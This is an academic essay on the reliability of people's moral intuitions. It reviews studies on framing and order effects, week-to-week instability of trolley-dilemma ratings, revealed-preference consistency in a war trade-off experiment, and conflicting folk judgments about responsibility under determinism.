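McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reject subtracting one group's result from the other's. They argue that the difference is not the probability that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that it hides differences between people.

Haidt and Baron gave each participant the car-sale stories in only one order. Suppose the two groups were alike, so that 88 percent of all the participants would have called the lie to a friend worse if they had started with the strangers, and 66 percent if they had started with the friends. Several different mixes of individual responses would produce those two figures. The table gives the two extremes, in percent.

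| Would call the lie to a friend worse | Fewest people switching | Most people switching |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 66 | 54 |
| Only when the strangers come first | 22 | 34 |
| Only when the friends come first | 0 | 12 |
| In neither order | 12 | 0 |
| **Total whose verdict depends on the order** | **22** | **46** |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 88, and the first and third rows add up to 66, so anywhere from 22 to 46 percent of people could be switching. In general, if a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other give the same answer, the share who would switch lies between the difference of *p* and *q* and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For the disease problem, that range is 50 to 94 percent.

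Demaree-Cotton's 22 percent is the lowest possible figure. It is correct if the order shifts answers in only one direction. She assumes this in an aside, saying she does not expect anyone who gave the answer their frame discourages to have answered differently under the other frame.

A small overall gap between two wordings can hide large effects in opposite directions, as a study on Demaree-Cotton's own list illustrates. Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save others, and described the person holding the gun as either "you" or "Jim". Among people without philosophical training, 19 percent said yes about "you" and 53 percent said yes about Jim. Among philosophers, 36 percent said yes about "you" and 9 percent about Jim. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the overall gap would have been less than 4 points, although the wording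 would have decided the verdict for at least 30 percent of people. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change from "you" to "Jim" is morally irrelevant, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. She may be right, but the wording would still have changed that many verdicts.

The same arithmetic makes it risky to call a judgment immune to framing because two groups gave similar answers. In another experiment on her list, two groups read different trolley cases first, and 46 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other found it acceptable to push the man off the footbridge. In principle, anywhere from 2 to 94 percent of the participants could have answered differently if they had read the other case first. A figure near 94 percent would be very odd, but the experiment can't rule out 10 or 20 percent.

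Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against treating Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent as a measure of reliability, because stable answers can still be wrong. If 20 percent of people switch and they see the two frames equally often, the switchers are right half the time. The others might all be right or all be wrong, so overall reliability could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. Andow also observes that framing effects alone could never show that intuitions are wrong more than half the time, because even if everyone switched, one of each person's two answers would be correct.

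Researchers have to give both versions to the same people to find out how many change their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of "some of our moral judgments". That conclusion is too limited to support the argument about intuitions in general. They also say that all earlier work on moral framing used between-subjects designs, which seems to conflict with a review by McDonald and colleagues from the same year that included within-subjects results from 19 articles.

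Within-subjects studies have their own weaknesses. A participant who remembers the first version may repeat her answer to look consistent, which hides a framing effect. Another may change his answer for reasons unrelated to the frame, and researchers will mistake this for a framing effect unless they also measure how often people change their answers to an identical question.

*Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, that compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but as better when they saw the two together. The same reversal appeared when the same people did both tasks. One plausible explanation is that a number of lives is hard to weigh with nothing to compare it to, while whether a killing is direct or indirect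 is obvious at once. If so, people who see both acts may be better placed to judge, and the separate ratings would deserve less weight.

### How large the effects are

McDonald and colleagues measured the average size of valence framing effects across the published literature. In valence framing, one version of a problem describes the options by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, and the other by their bad outcomes, such as lives lost. They searched three databases, found 3,613 articles, and kept the 109 that tested moral judgments and gave the options the same expected value in both versions. Those articles included 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

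Results from experiments that used different scales were converted into Cohen's *d* so that they could be combined. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a 10-point difference between the groups gives a *d* of 0.50. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

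The pooled effect in between-subjects experiments was *d* = 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. If ratings follow a bell curve and people approve of an option when their rating passes the midpoint between the two groups' averages, a *d* of 0.50 means that about 60 percent of one group approve and 40 percent of the other. That 20-point gap is about the same as the average gap in Demaree-Cotton's list, though her list consists mostly of order effects. The two sides disagree more about what framing effects imply than about how large they are.

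But the effect is probably smaller than the published experiments suggest. When results are plotted against sample size, chance should scatter the small studies evenly above and below the average. In this literature, small studies with weak effects were largely missing, and a cluster of results lay along the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weak results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. They applied a standard correction called trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary results until the plot is symmetrical. Adding 93 results lowered the estimate to *d* = 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. On the same bell-curve assumption, that is roughly 54 percent approval against 46.

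The correction is an educated guess, because small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as using stronger contrasts in wording. McDonald and colleagues settle on a range of about a quarter to half a standard deviation.

For within-subjects experiments, *d* was 0.67, a higher number than the between-subjects figure but not comparable with it. Between-subjects *d* is the average shift divided by how much people's answers vary, while within-subjects *d* uses how much their *changes* vary. A small shift can therefore produce a large within-subjects *d* if nearly everyone makes it.

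The size of the effect did not differ significantly between students and other participants, or between online and in-person experiments. It was also not significantly larger for stories with human lives at risk (*d* = 0.51) than for other stories (0.43). The original disease problem, however, gave a significantly larger effect (0.55) than all the other stories together (0.46).

Most of the evidence in that last comparison comes from one story. Of the 243 results, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used a modified version, for example with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Together they make up about 85 percent. Demaree-Cotton left the original out of her list because participants say which program they favor, not which would be morally right, but McDonald and colleagues counted a choice on behalf of other people as a moral judgment. Anyone who agrees with her, or who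 thinks that "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, has reason to doubt most of the evidence. There is strong evidence that wording affects choices between a sure thing and a gamble with other people's lives, but the evidence is much weaker for judgments about lies, broken promises and blame.

Wording also affects judgments about the trolley cases, which involve no gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people agree more readily to throw the switch when the question is worded as saving the five than when it is worded as killing the one. They added that the effects of wording and order were not always large and did not always appear.

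McDonald and colleagues think their results favor the doubters. They argue that an error rate that hardly matters in a questionnaire could be too high when a mistake would break up a family. They accept that science alone can't determine how much unreliability is too much.

### Smells, dirty desks and the words of the question

Other experiments changed the surroundings but kept the question the same. Psychologists had reported that people judge wrongdoing differently near a bad smell or after exposure to cleaning products, which seemed to count against moral intuition even more than the effects of wording did. A bad smell conveys no information about the act, so nobody can defend the change in judgment by claiming that the two versions differ in meaning.

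This evidence has not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on disgust in 2015 and, according to McDonald and colleagues, found a weaker effect than many moral psychologists had claimed. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, argues that later research has shown that priming effects do not occur. Priming here means influencing someone's judgment through an incidental cue, such as a hot cup of coffee in the hand or a dirty desk. The post also argues that philosophers should stop grouping framing effects with priming effects.

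"Do not occur" is a strong claim, since an experiment that finds nothing can rarely exclude a very small effect. But the distinction is useful, and it weakens one popular version of the objection to ordinary judgment. If a passing smell could reverse people's moral verdicts, it would be hard to collect trustworthy judgments at all. The effects of wording and order are much easier to deal with, because a researcher studying what people think about breaking a promise can word the question in two ways, compare the answers, and shuffle the order of the cases.

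### Verdicts that keep their direction but lose their strength

Andow grants, at least for the sake of argument, that framing rarely reverses people's moral verdicts. He argues that it is still a problem for moral philosophy, because it can change how strongly people feel about a verdict they would have reached either way.

He imagines John and Jane, who share two intuitions: that it is wrong to claim state benefits without being legally entitled to them, and that the state should give financial help to people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and only weakly about the second, while Jane is the other way round. A yes-or-no survey would find no difference between them, but they would probably design very different benefit systems.

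Most moral dilemmas involve considerations that pull in opposite directions. Andow cites the philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake, who doubts that people willing to push the man off the footbridge would deny that killing him counts against doing so. Practically everyone feels both considerations, and utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about how to weigh them. A frame that slightly strengthened one of them could therefore change a person's whole position, even if its direct effect lasted only a few minutes. Andow gives the example of a student whose class on climate change comes right after one on reproductive ethics every week for a term. If that order weakens her sense of what people owe to future generations, she may dismiss arguments she would otherwise have taken seriously, and write her thesis about something else.

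The experiments he cites do not isolate this effect very well. In one, people rated whether it was permissible to redirect a trolley in a variant called the Loop case. On a scale from 1 to 6, where the midpoint is 3.5, the average was 3.10 after they had read about a push and 3.82 after they had read the ordinary switch case, so it crossed from disagreement to agreement. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, order moved the average for the ordinary switch case between 2.68 and 4.08, also crossing the midpoint of a six-point scale. These look like changes of verdict as much as changes of strength. In a cleaner example from Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, the average rating was 4.28 out of 7 when the story was about "you" and 5.12 when it was about "John", both above the midpoint. But participants were rating how much control the person had over the outcome, which is not itself a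 moral judgment.

Andow's argument doesn't really depend on those numbers, because it follows from the way people weigh considerations against each other. It applies most strongly to researchers who ask for ratings. Asking only yes-or-no questions would miss changes in how strongly people hold a judgment, but a rating from 1 to 7 may partly reflect the framing.

### Order as a reason, and the chance to look again

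Some order effects may come from people trying to be consistent. In the trolley experiments, people who read about the push first judged the switch more harshly, while reading about the switch first hardly changed people's view of the push. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that throwing the switch also kills one person to save five, and condemn that too in order to be consistent. She is then reasoning from her first verdict, even if she reasons badly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that professional philosophers, who are practiced at comparing such cases, show order effects no smaller than other people's.

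This explanation does not account for people who approve of the switch and then reject the push. It also does not make the order morally relevant, since someone who had thought through both cases should reach the same two verdicts whichever she read first. Most experiments do not give participants the chance to reconsider both cases together, because they cannot return to the first question after answering the second.

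*Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference paper, examined what people do when they get that opportunity. In its main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In the first round, 62 percent of the paired answers were inconsistent, but the researchers counted any difference as inconsistent, even a 5 and a 6. The average gap was only about one point across all pairs, and about 1.7 points among the pairs that differed. Some participants may also have seen a relevant difference between cases that the researchers thought equivalent.

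In the second round, the researchers assigned people to one of three groups. The first judged the cases again on separate screens. The second saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. The third also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent. Inconsistency, measured by the total size of the gaps, fell by an average of 23 percent in the first group, 38 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. The advantage of seeing the cases together was statistically significant, but the further advantage of the explicit question was not and may have been due to chance.

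Across all three groups, people fully removed 46 percent of their original inconsistencies, left 30 percent unchanged and made 7 percent worse. Some of the improvement may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, since showing two nearly identical cases on one screen gives a fairly obvious hint. But people who judged the cases separately also became more consistent without that hint. *Fallible but improvable* argues on this basis that researchers should not dismiss people's moral judgments as unreliable merely because their first answers are often flawed.

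People who acknowledged that their answers conflicted were more likely to change them, but some left them inconsistent. Others made their answers consistent without ever saying that anything was wrong.

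## Testing one person's judgments against each other

Framing experiments vary how a case is presented and check whether the verdict changes. Researchers can also ask the same person the same question again a week later. Economists instead ask a long series of different questions and check whether a person's answers could all come from a single ranking of the options. Psychologists have applied the last two methods to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and the results seem to conflict. Many people answer differently after a week, yet within a single sitting most people's answers are almost perfectly consistent with a single ranking.

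### The same six dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six well-known dilemmas, including the footbridge case. In each, somebody could cause one death so that five others would live. Participants rated what the person should do on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, in the same order. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise. The results cover 288 people, nearly all of them British, who completed both rounds and passed the attention checks.

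Forty-nine percent of the ratings had changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14 percent of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that someone had switched between thinking the person in the dilemma should act and thinking they should not. Another 11 percent moved onto or off the midpoint. The ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so these people were not just hesitating around the middle. Reversals were least common for the dilemma called Transplant, at 8 percent, and most common for Gas, at 20 percent.

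If each dilemma has one right answer, at least 7 percent of all the answers (half the share of reversals) were wrong. That is a low minimum, but philosophers have used these dilemmas for decades to test their theories.

Researchers often summarise stability with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. For the six dilemmas, the correlations between the two rounds ranged from .55 to .74 and averaged .66. Helzer and colleagues had reported the same figure in 2017, after asking people for yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. They concluded that people's judgments, taken together, were highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication.

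The two figures measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and averaged the six. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers and then correlated the averages. Suppose a woman approves of the sacrifice in only the first three dilemmas one week and only the last three the next. She has changed four of her five answers, but her average is the same, so by Helzer's measure she is perfectly stable. Helzer's result is therefore good evidence that people who are more willing than others to sacrifice one person for several stay that way, but much weaker evidence that they will repeat their verdict on a particular case.

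Psychologists call a correlation of .70 or more adequate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this threshold is only a convention, and that it is hard to say what a figure just below it means for philosophy. They worry more about studies that use a single dilemma to decide whether someone is a utilitarian, since about one participant in seven would get a different label a week later.

The available comparisons do not suggest that judgments about these dilemmas are unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas were meant to be hard. Correlations for other measures of moral judgment run from .44, for an interview about moral problems, to .82, for agreement with general statements about purity. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and intervals.

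The data also help answer a question about framing that Demaree-Cotton left open, which is whether everyone runs some risk of switching or a minority switches all the time. If every answer had an independent 14 percent chance of reversing, about 40 percent of people would reverse none of their six answers, 40 percent would reverse one, and 16 percent two. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 16 percent, and only about 5 percent reversed three or more. Some people are probably steadier than others, but no small group of habitual switchers made most of the changes, so a designer couldn't fix the problem by excluding unreliable people.

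### Whether people had changed their minds for reasons

A reversal is not a defect if the person thought about the case during the week and found a good reason to change their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited everyone back for a third round, again after six to eight days. The analysis included 241 people.

People who had reversed their view of a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again between the second and third, with odds nearly five times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The researchers had expected a change made for a reason to last. The repeated reversals suggest that many of the early changes came from people who had no settled view of that case.

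The researchers also expected open-minded and reflective people to change their judgments more often, if reasons were responsible for the changes. Participants filled in questionnaires about how willing they were to revise their beliefs and how much they enjoyed thinking, and answered some arithmetic problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The scores barely predicted who would change. People who said they enjoyed thinking reversed their judgments slightly more often, and people who did well on the problems slightly less often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that the questionnaire about enjoying thinking was not very reliable.

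Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or talked about them with somebody. Nearly half said they had, and 16 percent of all participants said they had changed their mind as a result. Those participants made 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they were hardly more likely to reverse a rating than anyone else.

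This evidence is not conclusive. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and some may have forgotten a good reason. Some of the instability may also come from careless answering, since the questionnaire paid only a dollar and no real lives were at stake. Still, none of three quite different checks found that reasons explain most of the changes. A later section reports similar instability in repeated choices about who should receive a kidney.

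### How to catch a circle in someone's choices

Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) to test whether the judgments a person makes at one time are consistent with each other. Repeating a question can't test this, because it only shows whether a judgment has changed. If someone chooses one option when another was available, economists infer that she ranks the first at least as high as the second. Her choices violate GARP if a chain of these comparisons leads back to its start and at least one step is a definite preference.

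The following example uses two scenarios from an experiment about ending a war. Bombing cities would kill civilians but save soldiers by ending the war sooner. The numbers are in millions.

| Scenario | Options: civilians killed / soldiers killed | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 / 6, 1 / 4, 2 / 2, 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Second | 0 / 7, 1 / 4, 2 / 0 | 1 / 4 |

1. In the first scenario she could have chosen 1 / 4 but chose 3 / 0, so she ranks three million dead civilians at least as high as one million dead civilians and four million dead soldiers.
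2. In the second scenario she could have chosen 2 / 0 but chose 1 / 4, so she ranks one million dead civilians and four million dead soldiers at least as high as two million dead civilians.
3. Therefore, she ranks three million dead civilians at least as high as two million, with no soldiers dead in either case.

Nobody who cares about civilians could accept the third line. Her mistake is that she refused to lose two million soldiers to spare a million civilians in the first scenario, but accepted losing four million soldiers to spare the same number of civilians in the second.

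Neither choice looks odd by itself, and she never answered the same question twice. The chains can become long when there are many scenarios, and a single careless choice can create a dozen or more violations.

If someone thought all the options equally right, she could choose anything without contradicting herself, so economists running the test have to assume that she thinks it better when more people survive. They also assume that she would give up no more civilians to save each additional soldier than to save the one before. Someone with a consistent but unusual ranking could fail the test, so these assumptions, if anything, make people look less consistent than they are.

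### Twenty-one ways to end a war

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports how 1,745 American adults responded to the war dilemma. Each participant saw 21 scenarios in each of two conditions. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed varied from just over one to seven, and each scenario offered two to seven options. The researchers asked people to choose what they *felt* was morally right, because they wanted intuitions rather than deductions from a philosophical principle.

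In the basic condition, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other condition, some participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and the rest read that the soldiers were volunteers.

Random answers to the 21 scenarios would produce a median of 61 GARP violations out of a possible 152. In the basic condition, 71 percent of participants made none, compared with 77 and 78 percent in the other two conditions.

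These percentages somewhat overstate how consistent people are. Anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes automatically, because they choose the same way whatever the trade-off between civilian and soldier deaths. Results from people who chose at least one compromise, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers, are more informative.

| Percentage of participants | Basic condition | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
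|---|---|---|---|
| Always chose the same extreme | 31 | 38 | 46 |
| Chose at least one compromise | 64 | 57 | 47 |
| Compromisers who made no violation | 59 | 64 | 58 |

More participants passed when the soldiers were volunteers than in the basic condition, but mainly because more of them always chose the same extreme, and those who compromised did no better.

Even so, 58 to 64 percent is impressive. Guzmán and colleagues compared it with simulated participants who responded to the sacrifice required to save soldiers just as the real ones did on average, but otherwise chose at random. Almost all of the simulated participants had violations, and in the basic condition their median was 45. Most real compromisers who had any violations had only a few. Accidental clicks don't explain the compromises, since 85 percent of compromisers chose one in at least three scenarios.

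People also considered who had agreed to the war or to fight in it. They were more willing to sacrifice civilians who had supported the war, and less willing to sacrifice civilians when the soldiers had volunteered. Across the two conditions, 69 percent of participants never made a change in the wrong direction, such as killing more civilians when the civilians opposed the war than when they supported it. The same was true of less than 1 percent of simulated participants. This sensible behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary moral judgments are just unrelated reactions.

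Guzmán and colleagues explain the results with what they call a moral trade-off system. They propose that the mind unconsciously builds a temporary ranking of every outcome it can conceive of, then picks the highest-ranked one available. They argue that nobody could get the same result by conscious reasoning, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons.

They also claim, wrongly, that no inflexible rule could produce compromises without violations. Suppose the options are listed from the fewest civilians killed to the most, and someone always picks the middle one, or the one lower on the list if there are two in the middle. She will make no violations in any of the 21 scenarios. Her choices match those of someone who multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved, picks the option with the highest result, and favours the soldiers in a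 tie. That is a consistent ranking, so GARP can't be used to distinguish her from a person who weighs every life with care.

The participants as a group did not follow a rule like this. They saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and compromisers chose a compromise only 58 percent of the time when one was available. But some participants could have followed such a rule, so consistent choices don't prove that a person weighed anything.

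### Greene's reply

Guzmán and colleagues designed the experiment partly to test the dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, an American psychologist. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical paper, calls it perhaps the most influential theory to come out of research on these dilemmas. According to the theory, a fast emotional process typically leads people to reject the sacrifice, while slow, effortful reasoning typically leads them to approve of it because it saves more lives. A later section discusses Greene's argument about which of these judgments deserve trust.

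In 2012, Greene and the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggested that the emotional reaction works like an alarm, and that people experience it as an absolute demand they cannot weigh against other values. They called this speculative and asked for a test. If it were true, people should always choose one extreme or the other over a compromise. In the war experiment, 71 percent of participants compromised at least once.

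Greene answered in 2023 that his theory does not rule out compromise judgments. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, report that he also said the theory allows people to respond to incentives, and that he cited earlier work on how the mind combines an emotional aversion with an assessment of the consequences. They reply that he missed their main point, that the compromises are consistent with one another. The simulated participants had shown that responding to incentives isn't enough to produce this consistency, and the work he cited doesn't address how many civilians a person should be willing to kill.

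Cosmides and colleagues have the stronger argument about the absolute demand, but their claim that *no* version of the dual-process theory could explain the results goes too far. Greene could add a final stage in which the mind weighs the emotional reaction against the consequences and picks the option with the best total. This version would pass the test, although it might then differ little from the moral trade-off system. In *Dual process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary on a different criticism, Greene accepts that his theory "needs revision".

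A designer can leave most of this dispute to psychologists, because a person's choices in one sitting are consistent enough, whichever process produces them, for a program to summarise them as a ranking and use it to predict other choices.

### How both results can hold

Suppose that on Monday a woman counts one civilian's life as worth 1.6 soldiers' lives, and a week later as worth 2.4. On each day she answers all 21 war scenarios by choosing whatever saves the most by that day's weights. Neither set of answers contains a violation, because each comes from a single ranking. But six of her 21 answers completely reverse between the two days. For example, in the scenarios where killing one civilian saves two soldiers, she bombs the cities on Monday and spares them a week later. She bombs on both days where one civilian's death saves seven soldiers.

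Guzmán and colleagues' participants answered everything in about 15 minutes, so their weights had little time to drift. The proposed explanation allows for drift over longer periods, because the ranking supposedly fades once the person has finished with the problem. A week later the mind has to build a new ranking, which may differ slightly. This mechanism is a guess, and neither study can confirm it because neither gave the same people both tests, but it shows how the two results could be compatible.

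Part of the difference may also come from what each test can detect. Guzmán and colleagues took simulated participants with perfectly consistent records and changed one of their 21 answers at random. In the basic condition, 39 percent of them still had no violations. Someone who makes an occasional mistake can therefore have a clean record, though this is less likely with many mistakes. From one week to the next, people reversed about 14 percent of their answers. If people in the war experiment had reversed answers at random at that rate, they would have made roughly three mistakes each, and clean records among compromisers should have been much rarer than they were. People do seem to be steadier within a quarter of an hour than over a week.

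A more mundane possibility is that participants settled on an approach in the first few scenarios and stuck to it. Someone who decides early to save roughly half of each group will be consistent for the rest of the session, but may well start from a different idea next time.

The war experiment is encouraging for a designer who wants to predict what a person will choose in the next few minutes. To learn the person's settled moral view, the designer would have to ask on more than one day. For the woman in the example, averaging the weights from several days would give a ratio of about two soldiers to one civilian. That would be a better estimate than a single day's weights if she has a stable view and strays from it at random, but if she has no stable view, the average may describe a position she never held.

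### What a consistent ranking leaves out

GARP compares choices made under the same description. Guzmán and colleagues always described the options as numbers of deaths and did not test whether describing them as lives saved would change people's answers. If the wording changed how much weight people gave to civilians, a person could give 21 consistent answers in each version and still contradict themselves between the two.

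When participants in the experiment moved from one condition to the other, 78 percent changed some of their judgments, and about half of those people did not violate GARP in either condition. Guzmán and colleagues count this in their favour, which is reasonable because it matters whether soldiers volunteered. But people who changed their judgments because of the typeface would have produced the same pattern. GARP tests how choices fit together within one setting, so somebody still has to decide whether the difference between two settings is morally relevant.

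The test also doesn't measure whether a ranking is correct. In the basic condition, 14 percent of participants spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios, and 17 percent saved every soldier. Both groups were perfectly consistent by this test, but they disagreed about every scenario, so if any scenario has a right answer, at least one group got it wrong.

Most people in this experiment made coherent trade-offs between moral values, contrary to the objection that ordinary people cannot. Coherent trade-offs can still be mistaken, so that objection to intuition-based design remains.

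### An extra option that should make no difference

Consistent choosers should also ignore options that they have no reason to want. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a cheap radio and a better, more expensive one, and the shop then adds a third that costs as much as the better one but sounds worse. Nobody should buy the third radio, so adding it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. In practice, shoppers tend to become more likely to choose the better radio, because it now looks good by comparison. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

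The philosopher Peter Unger described a similar effect in moral judgment in his book *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, a trolley will kill six people unless a bystander intervenes. The bystander can divert the trolley so that it kills three others, cause a collision that kills two, or send a heavy man on roller skates into the trolley's path, which kills only him. Unger reported that people tend to favour using the heavy man, though they usually condemn a similar act when the only alternative is to do nothing. In 2015, Alex Wiegmann and Karina Meyer reported experiments in which adding options to such a dilemma made people more willing to sacrifice the heavy man.

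The options that kill two or three people are worse than killing the heavy man if one counts deaths, so they serve roughly the same purpose as the third radio. Someone who thinks doing nothing is better than killing him when those are the only choices should still think so when the bystander also has the option of killing two or three other people. Otherwise her ranking of the same two acts depends on which other options are available.

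The war experiment could not have found this effect. In every scenario, any option that killed fewer civilians killed more soldiers, so no option was worse than another in both respects. Researchers could test for it by adding "three million civilians and one million soldiers" to a list that already contains "three million civilians and no soldiers", and checking whether more people then choose the option that kills no soldiers.

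It is less obvious which list gives the better judgment. Unger trusted the longer one because he thought that having several options frees people from a habit of mind that stops them from seeing how much good an act would do. His opponents can answer that a series of options with fewer and fewer deaths makes people think about numbers and forget that they are using a man's body to stop a trolley. The same doubt arose about people who rated direct killing as worse when they saw it alone and as better when they saw it next to an alternative. A designer who collects judgments can at least find out which ones depend on the list by showing some people two options and others the same two plus a third.

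## Conflicts within everyday concepts of responsibility and intention

Wording, order and extra options affect how people apply a concept such as "wrong", but the concept itself may also be inconsistent. If the everyday concept of responsibility supports opposite verdicts about the same person, better questions won't remove the conflict. Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study how people apply philosophically important concepts, have found signs of such conflicts in judgments about responsibility and intention. A machine would need both concepts to tell an excuse from a lie.

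### Responsibility in a universe where everything has a cause

Determinism is the claim that earlier events and the laws of nature make every later event inevitable. Incompatibilists think nobody could be fully responsible for their actions if determinism were true, while compatibilists think people still could be. Philosophers on each side have claimed that ordinary people agree with them.

Nichols and Knobe (2007) reported evidence for both claims in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*. They asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries for lunch. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90 percent of the students thought our own universe is more like B.

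Some students then answered the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who wants to be with his secretary and sets up a device that burns down his house, killing his wife and three children. Seventy-two percent said that Bill is fully morally responsible. The longer story might have made students forget which universe Bill lived in, so another group read a single sentence in which he stabs his family. Half of them said he could be fully responsible, far more than the 14 percent who said this was possible when asked the abstract question.

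If Bill is fully responsible, then full responsibility is possible in Universe A. The majority answers therefore contradict each other, provided that "fully morally responsible" means the same in both questions. No student in these groups answered both questions. But if the groups were alike, at least 58 percent of the students were inclined to give both majority answers, because 72 percent and 86 percent add up to 158 percent. For the stabbing version, the minimum is 36 percent.

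Other experiments support both halves of the result. In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols report that people answer the abstract question similarly when it asks about free will or blame, and when the description omits the statement that each decision "had to happen". Majorities in India, Hong Kong, Colombia and the United States denied that anyone in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible, with no significant differences between the countries. For concrete cases, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found in 2005 that 83 percent of participants blamed a hypothetical bank robber even though a supercomputer had deduced the robbery from the laws of nature twenty years before his birth.

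### Emotion, concreteness or a different question

Nichols and Knobe are inclined to think that emotion distorts people's verdict on Bill. On this view, people have an incompatibilist concept of responsibility, and their horror at the murders stops them from applying it correctly.

Nichols and Knobe tested this by asking about two particular people. Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, and Mark cheats on his taxes, as each has done many times before. When the two men lived in Universe A, a clear majority said that Bill could be fully responsible, but most people said that Mark could not. In Universe B, most people thought either man could be. Both questions were about a specific act by a specific person, so the difference between abstract and concrete questions can't explain this result. Nichols and Knobe also cite an experiment in which people who had watched a video of a bully beating up a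 teenager held negligent people in unrelated cases more responsible than viewers of a neutral video did.

Emotion may still be too weak to explain the whole gap. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova pooled the available experiments in 2014 and concluded that emotional reactions make little difference to judgments about free will. People may also need emotion to judge responsibility properly. Nichols and Knobe acknowledge that people whose psychological illnesses impair their emotions sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions, which would be surprising if emotion only got in the way. Kimbrough, a critic of their study, denies that it shows that the concrete verdicts are emotional errors and questions whether the abstract ones are reliable.

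A designer who accepts the emotional explanation would rely on people's calm judgments and discount their judgments about murderers. A machine built this way that also treated determinism as true would hold nobody fully responsible for anything. Nichols and Knobe add that a judgment distorted by emotion can still be correct, so Bill may deserve blame even if emotion explains why people blame him.

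Walter Sinnott-Armstrong offered another explanation in a 2008 paper, "Abstract + Concrete = Paradox". He argued that people think about general questions and particular individuals in different ways, which produce conflicting answers about responsibility. He suspected that other philosophical paradoxes have the same source. On this account, the everyday concept has two conflicting parts, and removing emotion would not leave a single consistent concept. The conflict may extend beyond responsibility, since Nichols found in *Folk intuitions on free will* that people treat human action as determined in some contexts and undetermined in others.

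Nichols and Knobe suggest this could happen if the mind has a fast, unconscious system for assigning responsibility that has no access to what a person believes about determinism. Its verdicts would resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. But a compatibilist could argue that the unconscious system detects something the rest of the mind misses, so identifying two systems would not settle which to trust.

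A machine that copied a two-part concept of responsibility could tell an ethics committee that nobody in a determined world is responsible, and then blame a nurse for giving the wrong dose. Its designers might avoid this by leaving out the abstract part. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that people's moral judgments were affected by whether they thought a particular person was able to choose, but not by their general beliefs about whether free will exists. A hospital robot could therefore work out what the nurse knew and could do without taking a position on determinism. It would behave sensibly on the ward, although the human concept would still contain the contradiction.

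The two groups' answers may also not contradict each other, because the groups may have answered different questions. Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that when people hear that earlier events completely cause every decision, they take this to mean that a person's own thoughts and wishes make no difference. Nobody would be responsible in a universe like that. But the story about Bill describes what he wants and decides to do, so his wishes do make a difference. Knobe and Nichols think Nahmias is on the right track, but they doubt that people are simply confused. They cite an experiment in which people gave the same incompatibilist answers even when the description traced an action through a chain of the person's own mental processes.

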